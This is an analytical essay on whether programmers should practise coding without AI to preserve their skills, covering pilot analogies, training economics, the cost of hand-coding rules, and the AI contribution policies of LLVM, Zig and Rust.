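In *LLM's shouldn't always land the plane*, Saunders, a working programmer, argues that programmers should keep writing some code so that they can work when their internet connection or Anthropic's servers fail, just as pilots have to be able to land in fog. The comparison comes from a flight into Salzburg in low cloud, when the crew told passengers to switch off their phones because the aircraft was going to land automatically. Saunders looked up why aircraft don't always do this and read that pilots need the practice. In the story, however, the autopilot landed in the fog. Pilots practise in good weather and leave some of the hardest landings to the machine, so the example is a good argument for practising in easy conditions but a poor one for expecting people to handle the hardest ones.

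### Where programmers differ from pilots

Pilots and programmers both have to take over when automation fails, but pilots often have much less time to do it. The Air France crew had only minutes. Most bugs can wait until morning, and a developer can read the documentation, ask a colleague, or try something and undo it. A pilot who is out of practice may therefore lose the aircraft, while a programmer might only need three hours for a fix that used to take one.

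Another difference, which gets less attention, is that a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly without it, while a developer whose AI-written program fails can usually still ask the AI to find the fault. Developers have to manage alone only if the AI is unavailable, is not allowed near the system, or cannot solve the problem. Saunders worries about unavailability, but an outage at one AI company usually ends within hours, and developers can often use another company's model in the meantime. Problems that the AI cannot solve are a better reason to stay in practice.

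Pilots also need a licence, and those who miss their required landings can't carry passengers until they make them up. Most programmers need no licence, so no authority could bar them from working for lack of practice. *The Software Pilots Manifesto* says that nobody is clearly accountable when AI-generated software causes harm, and it calls on engineers to become "software pilots" who oversee the AI, intervene and take responsibility. But someone can take responsibility for code without writing any, so accountability would not by itself maintain anyone's coding skills. A law that required hand-coding would also have to define who counts as a programmer, now that people who have never learned to code can produce software by describing it.

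A regulator would then need a standard. Examiners can measure how far a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, and those in Ebbatson's study nearly always agreed on a grade. Programming has no agreed equivalent. Borg and colleagues call developer productivity "notoriously difficult to define" and use a framework that splits it into five dimensions, including satisfaction and collaboration. Their participants disagreed about when the task was finished. One said the actual changes took less than five minutes, while another worked for nine hours and modified 27 files. An examiner would have to decide which of them was the better programmer. A narrower test, of whether a developer can find a fault planted in an unfamiliar program, would be easier to grade.

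Unlike pilots, programmers can practise safely on ordinary work. Airlines need simulators because stalling a passenger aircraft for practice would be too dangerous, and even landing one by hand carries some risk. In programming, automatic tests and a reviewer can catch mistakes before they reach users. But ordinary work mostly involves ordinary problems, so a developer could write code by hand every week and never practise for an emergency.

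### On-call engineers

For software engineers, the nearest thing to a cockpit emergency is a service failure while they are on call. Companies that run online services have engineers take turns responding to failures at any hour. A failure comes without warning, every minute may cost money, and the engineer may never have read the code involved.

Even then, the usual first step is to restore the previous version of the program, which takes little coding skill. Sometimes that isn't enough. If a faulty change has been overwriting customers' records all night, restoring the old version won't repair them, and someone has to work out which records are wrong and why.

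As agents improve, they will probably resolve the easy incidents first, which leaves engineers with less practice and harder cases. Suppose that a team of ten engineers has 50 incidents a year, or five each. If an agent resolves 90% of them, five a year remain, and each engineer handles

5 / 10 = 0.5

a year, or one every two years. That is how often American airline pilots must practise a full stall, but the pilots do it in a simulator with an instructor, and the engineers would be doing it on a live system at night.

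Writing a routine function by hand each Friday would do little to prepare an engineer for a night on call without AI. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study could still steer well, but many lost track of where they were or misdiagnosed a failed instrument. If programmers are similar, which nobody has tested, they need practice at tracing a failure from a vague symptom. A team could plant faults in a copy of its own system and have engineers find them without AI. The faults would have to vary, because pilots who had rehearsed a few familiar failures did no better on unfamiliar ones. Using the team's own system would also maintain the engineers' understanding of its code, which they need on call as much as general skill.

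Drills like these could be limited to people who go on call. If every programmer had to do them, much of the practice time would go to people who never face an emergency.

### Why employers may not pay for practice

A developer who can debug without AI is useful to almost any software company, which makes it hard for one company to profit from paying for developers to practice this skill. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) gives the standard analysis of such "general" training. If a year of practice costs a company $10,000 in lost output and makes the developer worth $15,000 a year more to every employer, other companies will offer the developer $15,000 a year more. The current employer must then match the offer or lose the developer, and in either case it doesn't recover the $10,000.

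In Becker's theory, the developer can pay for training instead of the firm, for example by accepting $10,000 less during the year of practice in return for a higher salary afterwards. He therefore didn't draw the common conclusion that firms will train too little. *Beyond Becker* points out that, in this theory, workers get too little training only if they can't afford to pay for it. Junior developers with student loans may not be able to. Developers' self-reports also suggest that they have trouble judging how much unaided skill they have lost, and they are unlikely to take a pay cut for practice they don't realize they need.

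Real labour markets give employers some reason to pay. When it is hard to change jobs, or hard for other companies to tell who is skilled, pay rises by less than the worker's value does. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, show that firms may then pay for general training. If the developer's salary has to rise by only $3,000, the company gains

15,000 − 3,000 − 10,000 = $2,000

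in the first year and will go ahead. If the salary has to rise by $6,000, the company loses $1,000 and won't, even though the practice is worth $5,000 more than it costs. Firms can therefore provide some training and still provide too little.

Knowledge of a company's own code is worth much less to other employers, so the company can keep more of the return on teaching it. Employers therefore have a stronger reason to pay for engineers to learn the company's code than to pay for training in general debugging. A company acting in its own interest might have its engineers read the payment system's code but leave them to practise programming in their own time.

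*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It models a company deciding how much work to give employees who are worse at it than the AI. Giving them work lowers output today but builds skill that the company can use when the AI fails. If employees can't leave, the company gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. If they can leave and salaries are standardised, companies also compete for staff by offering jobs that build valuable skills. The practice may then shift to the most skilled of these employees, because they gain the most in the labour market from extra skill. If the model is right, competition for talent could leave beginners with the least practice, though they are the most likely never to acquire the skill.

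The model also treats the quality of an AI's work separately from how often it fails. Greater reliability can lead a company to offer more practice or less, because practice can be most valuable when reliability is between the extremes. If the AI never fails, employees have no failures to prepare for, and if it fails constantly, it is barely worth using.

Someone who fully expects AI to erode skills may still choose to use it heavily, as Caosun and Aral (2026) show in *The Augmentation Trap*. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), workers can end up worse off than if AI had never existed, either because the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than they do or because the firm ignores what their skill is worth to them. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to protect a skill that the team will need in five years. The manager also would not see the loss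 in output figures, since output rises whether or not people are losing skill.

Waiting to see what happens could also do harm. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who copy their more successful peers, gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on AI. In the model, two populations with the same use of AI and the same average skill can end up at opposite extremes, depending on whether the experts are among the AI users or the non-users. People who have lost their skills would work poorly for a while without AI, so few of them give it up. All these models show why companies might fail to act if reliance on AI erodes skill, but they assume that it does, so they aren't evidence for it.

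Many developers are under pressure to write less code by hand. *Forbidden to Write Code by Hand*, a post by a developer early in their career, describes an informal expectation at AI-focused companies that agents will do the coding. It also describes teams building systems that let staff assign small changes to an agent by chat message. A developer who spends a day on a fix that a colleague's agent finishes in an hour will look unproductive, however much they learned from it. A company-wide requirement to code by hand would at least protect developers who want to practise from that comparison.

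### What a rule would cost

Suppose that AI multiplies a developer's speed by *s*, and that a rule makes them spend a share *h* of their working hours coding by hand. Their output, compared with what they would produce by hand all the time, falls from *s* to

*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*.

As a share of what they produced before the rule, the loss is

*h*(1 − 1/*s*).

The part in brackets is the share of time that AI saves. If *s* = 3, AI saves two-thirds of the time, so an hour of hand-coding wastes 40 minutes.

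The effect of a hand-coding rule on output depends heavily on whether the rule covers hours or tasks. If developers do a tenth of their tasks by hand and the rest with AI, that tenth takes much more than a tenth of their time. The share of output lost is then 1 − 1/(1 + *h*(*s* − 1)), where *h* is the share of tasks done by hand and *s* is how many times as long a task takes by hand as with AI.

| Speed with AI | Output lost if 10% of hours are by hand | Output lost if 10% of tasks are by hand |
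|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 times | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 times | 9.0% | 47.4% |

A company that wants a lasting rule on coding by hand should set it in hours rather than tasks. Requiring hand coding for a fixed share of working hours reduces output by at most that share, while the output lost by requiring it for certain tasks grows steadily as AI improves.

Measured speed-ups give an idea of the cost of one day a week. In Borg and colleagues' first phase, AI users had a median time 30.7% shorter than the others, though participants were not randomly assigned to use AI. A weekly day without AI would cost

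0.2 × 30.7% ≈ 6.1%

of output. Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, cite workplace trials in which developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. At that speed, four days with AI and one without produce as much as

4 × 1.26 + 1 = 6.04

days of hand-coding, compared with 6.3 for five days with AI. The loss is about 4%, and the team is still well ahead of one that never uses AI. Both figures come from older tools, and the cost would be higher with current agents if they save more time.

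The most direct argument that teams can spare the time to code by hand comes from *No AI Fridays*, a half-joking web page by lazilyevaluated that urges them to switch off their AI assistants every Friday. It argues that if the productivity gains from AI are so big, giving up one day a week shouldn't be a difficult trade-off. That is only partly right, because bigger gains also mean that a team loses a larger share of its output by giving up the day. A team that works three times as fast with AI loses 13% of its weekly output by coding by hand on Fridays, compared with 7% for a team that works one and a half times as fast. But the faster team still produces 2.6 times as much as it would without AI, so it can more easily absorb the loss.

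These calculations overstate the loss in some ways. A sensible team would hand-code the tasks on which AI saves little time, and the loss applies only to the time programmers spend coding. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many hours of hand coding would be enough to maintain their skills, so a company could require it for 10% of coding hours and get almost no benefit.

A company can still work out how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose ten developers cost $2 million a year and their output is worth about that. At *s* = 1.5, coding by hand for 10% of their hours costs about $67,000 a year. If an outage costs the company $10,000 an hour, the practice would have to prevent nearly seven hours of outage a year to pay for itself. A company whose outages are rare or cheap would probably never recover the money.

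### AI-free days and other rules at work

Few companies are on record as requiring programmers to code by hand. The web page *No AI Fridays* lists only one adopter, the open-source web library htmx, whose self-described chief executive wrote the page. Some engineers choose to code by hand. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025) describes starting the practice after worrying that heavy use of AI would weaken their skills. Neither source reports a test of whether the practice works.

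Larger companies have mostly considered general advice or measures with other aims. *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников* (Лубнина, 2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend AI-free days, like school tests without calculators. It also reports that the file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect staff from "cognitive atrophy". These might help people in other ways, but solving puzzles doesn't give them practice at finding faults in a program.

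Amazon told its software engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI, but *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated...* (Kobie, 2026) describes this as a response to surging consumption of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. *AI Play Pause Days*, an exercise from the team-software company Atlassian, has people work one day with AI and one day without it to learn where the tool helps. The exercise isn't meant to preserve skill, and two days would be too few to do so. But a team that repeated it every year with comparable tasks could find out whether its unaided work was getting worse.

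An AI-free day also bans some uses of AI that seem to help people learn. In the steering experiments, students often did better when they used AI for hints or explanations, and a beginner with no help may get stuck. *No AI Fridays* makes one useful exception, for tools that automatically review code. These reverse the usual arrangement, since the developer writes the code and the AI criticises it, and the developer can learn from the comments.

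Other rules control when people turn to AI. Singh and colleagues write that Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before using AI, and that some workplaces make people handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access. Kam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose as a principle that automation should not take over the tasks through which developers learn skills they will need later. They started from this principle in their interviews and workshops with 21 expert users of AI, and did not test it.

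Rules like these suit beginners better than a weekly day of practice does. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent years developing the judgement to direct it, and that fewer people are now getting that experience. Occasional practice may be enough for a senior developer to maintain the skill, but one day a week could be far too little for a junior who is still acquiring it.

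Employers could also have applicants write code without AI in job interviews. This would give developers a reason to practise at their own expense, as they should under Becker's theory, and would help companies see who has the skill. But developers would practise whatever the interviews tested, which might be short puzzles rather than debugging, and many would stop once they had the job.

All these rules are hard to enforce. Even in Shen and Tamkin's short pilot sessions, many people used AI after being told not to. If a company blocks its AI tools for a day, people can put off their hard tasks until the tools are available again.

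### Tools that teach while the agent works

Some AI tools have modes designed to preserve learning. Claude Code's learning mode leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write, and ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from students using other tools. In the *AI Cosmos* trial, the hands-on version produced the largest average gains both among students who started out stronger and among those who started out weaker. But professionals with a deadline may not accept a tool that leaves work for them to do.

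Researchers have tested at least one teaching tool on working developers, but it teaches prompting rather than coding by hand. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes a tutor that asks developers questions inside their code editor to help them write better prompts for generating code. Fifteen developers at one organisation used it for a single 60-minute session and liked it. The study did not measure how much they retained, and better prompting would not maintain their debugging skills.

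Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, have a more ambitious design. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside Claude Code and tries to restore some of what developers used to learn by accident while searching for a solution. It works in four steps:

- For each change, the agent records what it did, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
- SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the developer seems to know already, and discards anything familiar or trivial.
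- If it finds a likely gap, it puts a question in a queue for the developer to answer in their own words.
- A weak answer leads to a short lesson and a second question, and SHIELD updates the map.

In the paper's example, a payment program keeps resending a message at fixed intervals. The agent changes it to wait longer after each failure and to vary the wait at random. SHIELD then prompts the developer for the key insight behind the change, which is that thousands of programs retrying at once could overwhelm a recovering server.

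If the research on recall applies here, developers should learn more by answering in their own words than by reading a summary. But they still don't find the fault themselves, so SHIELD could teach them why a fix works without making them better at debugging. Mehra and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture report promising feedback from coworkers who were shown the prototype, but they have not yet studied whether developers learn from it.

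SHIELD is designed to let developers answer its questions whenever they like, so that it doesn't interrupt their work. Other researchers have built "teach-back gates", which make people explain AI-written code before they can accept it. A gate is more annoying but harder to ignore. A developer like the zic-zac-zoe student who knowingly skipped most reviews could easily let SHIELD's questions pile up, or paste them into the agent.

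## How LLVM, Zig and Rust treat AI help from new contributors

Open-source projects depend on beginners becoming experts, because many of their future maintainers, the people trusted to approve changes, will start by contributing a small fix. A newcomer submits a fix as a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it, asks questions and requests corrections, often over several rounds. Some newcomers come back with bigger changes, and a few eventually become maintainers and review other newcomers' work.

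Review is therefore a form of teaching. When the Rust Project collected its members' views on AI in February 2026, Ralf Jung wrote that training new contributors is one reason reviewers spend so much time on newcomers' work. Loris Cro writes in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that helping a newcomer finish a change often takes a maintainer more effort than making the change directly.

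AI lets people flood reviewers with bad code, and lets newcomers submit good code without learning anything. The LLVM, Zig and Rust compiler projects have responded with quite different rules.

| | LLVM | Zig | Rust's main repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Allowed if the contributor has reviewed it and can answer questions | Banned | Allowed as an experiment, if a reviewer agrees beforehand |
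| AI on issues for beginners | Banned | Banned | Advised against |
| Asking AI about the code | Allowed | Banned if the contributor shares the result | Allowed |

### LLVM's reserved problems

LLVM is a set of components for building compilers, used by Rust and many other languages. LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tools they like, as long as they review everything an AI writes before asking anyone else to review it. They must label contributions that contain a lot of AI-written material and be able to answer questions about their work. The policy advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand, and warns them that passing a maintainer's feedback to an AI "doesn't help anyone grow".

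LLVM bans the use of AI to fix issues labeled "good first issue", a label maintainers put on small problems that suit newcomers. *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025) added the ban in December 2025, on the grounds that these issues exist to help newcomers get to know the code. The current policy also states that the issues are generally not urgent, so the project gains little from having an AI fix them.

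The rule also covers experienced contributors, which is sensible because beginners' issues can run out. Someone with a coding agent could fix a month's supply in an afternoon, leaving none for a newcomer who never uses AI. Nicholas Nethercote, who works on Rust's compiler, wrote that an AI that fixes an easy issue "steals a human's learning opportunity". The experiments on students and programmers could not have detected this harm because they measured only the effects on people who used the AI.

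Duller work may be disappearing in the same way. A contributor called rami3l told the Rust Project that AI had done more than 80% of a large rewrite of tests for rustup, Rust's installer, with rami3l checking the results. Cargo, Rust's package manager, had earlier crowdsourced a similar job. Some of the people who helped were presumably newcomers, who now have one fewer easy way to start contributing.

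LLVM forbids using AI tools to fix these issues at all, which is broader than its stated objection to "fully automating" the fix. It is unclear whether a newcomer would break the rule by asking a chat assistant what an unfamiliar function does and then writing the fix alone. That newcomer would be using AI deliberately and probably learning from it.

On all other issues, LLVM relies on contributors being able to answer questions. In effect, this tests whether they understand the code, but they can still get help, because the discussion is in writing and they can paste each question into an AI. Several Rust reviewers complained about people who do this. Jung wrote that the reviewer is then effectively programming with an AI agent, "but with a terrible UI".

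### Contributor poker

Zig is a programming language with a much smaller organisation behind it. Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans AI-written code and prose, even when paraphrased. Contributors may not use AI to find bugs, correct their spelling or translate their comments, though they may write in their own language. These rules apply only in the project's official spaces, so people who just program in Zig can use any tools.

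Cro, who manages the community at the Zig Software Foundation, explained the ban in April 2026. Cro argued that a project bets on the contributor rather than on their first pull request, much as poker players are said to play the person and not the cards. This is because most of the value comes later, if the contributor stays and becomes trusted and productive. One of Cro's examples is Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography library Cro considers invaluable.

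Some invented numbers show how the bet works. Suppose that helping with a newcomer's first change takes a maintainer three hours longer than writing it would have. One newcomer in 20 stays and eventually saves the project 200 hours. The average return on each newcomer is

200 / 20 − 3 = 7 hours.

If only one in 100 stays, it is

200 / 100 − 3 = −1 hour.

In this example, a maintainer should help newcomers if at least 1.5% of them stay. Cro defends the ban by arguing that helping AI users is less likely to be worth a maintainer's time. Some sent code that did not compile, and some made a first pull request of 10,000 lines. Others sent plausible code and denied using AI, but revealed that they had used it by repeating an AI's mistakes when reviewers asked questions.

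Cro accepts that someone could use AI and still be a good contributor. But Zig already receives more pull requests than its core team can review, and Cro thinks it would be irrational to bet on AI users when plenty of other people are available. The programmer Willison (2026) interprets this argument about odds more strongly, writing that even if AI helps someone submit a perfect pull request, reviewing it does nothing to help Zig gain a trustworthy contributor. That goes too far, because a person who used AI to understand the code may learn a lot from the review.

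Cro's argument also depends on having a surplus of newcomers. In *Interesting LLM policy for the Zig language*, a discussion among Haskell programmers, the maintainer of beam, a database library, says that outsiders find it hard to understand. AI seems to have given some of them the confidence to contribute, and the maintainer thinks their contributions are high quality. A project short of newcomers, like beam, loses more by turning AI users away. If these contributors come back, beam will have benefited from taking a chance on AI users, which Cro refuses to do.

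### What Rust's members said about skill

In February, the Rust Project collected comments on AI from people who disagreed about nearly everything. Many of them objected to AI on ethical grounds unrelated to skill. nikomatsakis summarised the comments in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers* and warned readers not to treat them as the project's own view.

The summary reports that many commenters felt AI had weakened their coding skills or their understanding of how the code works. Both comments it quotes as examples are about understanding, which is a separate problem from losing skill. Jieyou Xu finds it hard to form a mental model of code that someone else wrote. Nethercote cites the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that a program exists partly in its programmers' heads, so a project loses something when they leave even if it keeps all the code.

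The clearest account of skill decay came from blyxyas, who works on Clippy, a tool that catches common mistakes in Rust code. After about three months with an AI extension in the code editor, blyxyas could no longer review code as fast as before or fix bugs with the same mental clarity. This is weak evidence, because blyxyas reported no measurements and also opposes AI for other reasons. Another member, Nadrieril, described feeling mentally lazier on any program where they had used AI even a little.

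Jung was more worried about people who never acquire the skill. Jung wrote that AI tools can be great for experts, but that "using them too much too early" can stop someone from becoming one. A member called oli-obk had similar concerns and concluded that established members could use AI because they had already earned trust, but that new contributions should be obviously free of it. One reason was that someone using AI can appear competent for quite a while, so a reviewer may spend months mentoring a person who is not learning.

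TC, a member of the language team, wrote that developers must keep AI models "within the flight envelope", meaning the conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. The metaphor referred to the limits of the models, not the skills of the people using them. It was the closest anyone came to comparing programmers with pilots who practise manual flying.

### Careful use, and how long it lasts

Members on both sides agreed that careful and careless use lead to very different results. Jayan Sunil, who helps sort incoming bug reports, wrote that the problem is how people use AI, and that maintainers mostly notice AI use when it is done badly. Cro's bad experiences may therefore not be representative of AI users in general.

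Sunil added that the cases maintainers notice are usually the only ones that cause trouble. That is true of the burden on reviewers but not of learning, because a newcomer whose AI-written code is good enough to pass unnoticed may be learning as little as one whose code is terrible.

Some members doubted that people can keep checking AI output carefully. Nethercote thought that close supervision of AI works for "a senior developer with iron discipline", but that most people become less vigilant over time. The compiler developer lcnr had accepted several code comments from an AI without realising they were wrong. Nadrieril found it more tiring to review AI-written code thoroughly than to write it, and seriously doubted that anyone would review it thoroughly every time. If they are right, a policy that depends on contributors checking AI output will work less well as contributors get used to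 that output.

### The policy Rust adopted

In August 2026, the Rust Project announced that five of its teams had adopted a policy for the repository that contains the language's compiler and standard library. The *LLM Usage Policy* lets contributors use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chat assistants and coding agents, to answer questions, analyse and review, "but not to create". They may have an AI generate solutions, provided they learn from these and then write their own from scratch. This is close to the distinction between deliberate use and delegation, although an AI's solution retyped with small changes would look much the same to a reviewer as one written from scratch.

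The main exception is an experiment that lets contributors submit AI-written code if a reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it. Newcomers must first talk to that reviewer. All contributors must disclose the AI's role and test the code thoroughly, and both author and reviewer must commit to understanding it fully. The code must also be very unlikely to break the compiler's safety guarantees, though established members may use their own judgement about that. If more than half of the changes merged in six weeks are AI-written, the project will stop merging AI-written changes for at least ten days.

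Nelson (2026), who wrote the original version of Rust's policy, gives the reasons for it in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Nelson explains that a polished pull request used to indicate that its author had made an effort, understood the code and probably wanted to be mentored. Now it may indicate none of these, so reviewers can no longer tell who is worth teaching. They had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson was writing. Nelson also cites Isaac Asimov's story *Profession*, in which most people learn their trade instantly from tapes, but somebody still has to be able to make the tapes.

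Rust labels its equivalent of LLVM's reserved issues "E-easy". The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code* tells contributors not to use AI on them because "those are meant for you to write the code yourself". This is a guideline rather than a rule, so it is weaker than LLVM's ban. The guide also suggests questions for contributors to ask themselves before submitting, such as why their test triggers the bug and what they are still unsure about. Anyone who needs a reviewer for AI-written code can ask in a mentoring channel.

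### Protecting learning costs time

If AI wrote flawless code, LLVM's rule that contributors check AI output and Rust's demand for extra tests would lose most of their purpose. LLVM would still have the same reason to keep AI away from good first issues, because a newcomer who lets AI do all the work learns no more from a perfect fix than from a bad one. Zig's ban serves both to protect code quality and to develop contributors. Zig would still have a reason to invest in people, but most of Cro's evidence about AI users concerns poor submissions.

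Limiting poor submissions saves reviewers time, but helping newcomers learn takes more of it. Suppose a good agent could fix a beginner's issue and a reviewer could check the fix in 20 minutes. If a newcomer instead takes a week and needs three hours of help, the project spends an extra two hours and 40 minutes on the newcomer's education. Under LLVM's "golden rule", reviewing a contribution should cost maintainers less than the project gains from it. A newcomer's first fix often fails that test unless the project counts what the newcomer may contribute later.

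A project short of reviewers may therefore be tempted to keep the rules that save time and neglect those that take up time. Cro admits that some good pull requests to Zig have waited a long time for review, and that this may have driven away valuable contributors. Banning AI removes some of the competition for reviewers' attention, but newcomers whose handwritten work isn't reviewed don't learn from review either.

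### If nobody can tell who used AI

Members of the Rust Project objected that a ban would be hard to enforce. Turbo87, who works on Rust's package registry, predicted that people would not disclose their use of AI, and preferred a rule requiring disclosure. But a disclosure rule is no easier to enforce, since a reviewer who can't detect AI use also can't tell when someone has failed to disclose it.

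Cro replies that this objection misses the point, because Zig judges a person over many exchanges, and someone who doesn't understand their own code will eventually show it. This is a good answer for careless users, but not for those who hide their AI use well. Still, Zig would consider a contributor who understands the code, answers questions and stays for years a successful bet.

Rust's policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It is meant to remove "plausible deniability", so that anyone who breaks the rules does so knowingly. Lying about AI use breaches the project's code of conduct and can lead to a ban. Reviewers are not supposed to investigate contributors for AI use or treat writing style as evidence of it, partly because people writing in a second language are among the most likely to be falsely accused.

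LLVM largely avoids having to determine whether AI wrote a contribution by letting maintainers reject any that does not seem worth their time. But its rule on good first issues prohibits even good AI-written fixes, so there the project has to rely on contributors' honesty. Newcomers who came to learn at least have a reason to comply, since they would miss out on that learning if they cheated.

### People who already use AI well

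When Rust published its policy, a contributor who had submitted more than 100 pull requests over more than a decade objected in the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. They believed that AI now improved their work. After they disclosed using it, their request for a reviewer ended up in the mentoring channel, which they called "extremely patronizing, bordering on insulting".

Another participant replied that the contributor had managed without AI for a decade and could do so again while the project experimented, and mentioned a planned survey of maintainers and recent contributors. Asking a volunteer to work without AI for a while may be reasonable, but it does not answer the complaint that the policy treats good work as suspect. Protecting beginners does not justify restricting someone with that much experience either, except on the issues reserved for beginners. The justification has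 to be the effort that review takes, or the project's wish to have people who understand its code.

Disabled contributors have a different concern. One person in the thread has repetitive strain injury in both wrists and relies on AI word completion to type less. The policy allows trivial completions if they are disclosed, and a participant defending the policy thought even the disclosure requirement probably went too far. Zig's rules make no exception for such tools.

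A project might lose contributors whether it accepts or rejects AI. Jung pointed out that AI agents are expensive, so contributing costs more if a project comes to expect them. Rust's policy therefore forbids requiring contributors to use AI. oli-obk guessed that supporting AI would drive away more newcomers than rejecting it would. Cro is willing to lose some good contributors who use AI, while LLVM's policy gives AI users the most freedom of the three.

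### Judging only the code

Someone who cares only about quality might say that a project should accept any correct and useful change, and that whether the author learned anything is the author's concern.

Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic bought in December 2025, keeps its own modified copy of Zig. Its developers changed that copy to make Bun compile four times as fast, but said they did not plan to offer the improvement to Zig because Zig bans AI-written contributions. Willison notes that, according to a core Zig contributor, the project would have declined the change anyway because it had implications for the language itself.

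That answer illustrates Nelson's reply to the objection, which is that reviewers spend much of their time deciding whether a change is a good idea and how it will fit with later ones, and that the code may be the least important part. Nethercote, who expected to hear "Judge the code, not the coder" a lot, similarly argued that a project includes the people who share an understanding of what it does and why. TC, who is enthusiastic about AI, added that an outsider who runs an AI without understanding the result is of little help to maintainers, because the maintainers could run the AI themselves.

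LLVM comes closest to accepting the objection. Its golden rule compares a contribution's value with the effort needed to review it, and its policy gives the example of a pull request with a computer-checked proof of correctness. But LLVM also sees new maintainers as part of what sustains the project, so it doesn't judge beginners' issues by the code alone. This reasoning holds only while projects need people to maintain them. If AI could eventually do that job, a project would gain much less from training newcomers, though the newcomers might still want the training.

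### Whether newcomers stay

None of the three policies cites figures on how many newcomers stay, learn or become maintainers, and neither do Cro and Nelson. The Rust Project hopes to collect some evidence by labeling AI-written pull requests and giving members a private channel to discuss whether the contributors are learning and contributing again. The project announced its policy only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how many people who start under it will become maintainers.

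Simple retention rates could also mislead. Suppose that a project gets 100 newcomers a year who write their own code, and 20 of them return. It then allows AI, and another 300 people arrive, of whom three return. The share of newcomers who return falls from 20% to

23 / 400 ≈ 6%,

although the project has gained three contributors. Banning AI would restore the 20% without having helped anyone learn. The three extra people might or might not be worth the time spent reviewing 300 submissions, which the retention rate does not reveal.

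A contributor can return five times and rely on the same agent each time, so repeat contributions don't necessarily show learning either. Projects could learn more by following people who started on beginners' issues and recording who later fixes harder problems, answers reviewers' questions without help and reviews other people's code. LLVM could compare those who started before and after December 2025. But AI tools have improved a lot since then, so even a clear difference might have little to do with the rule.
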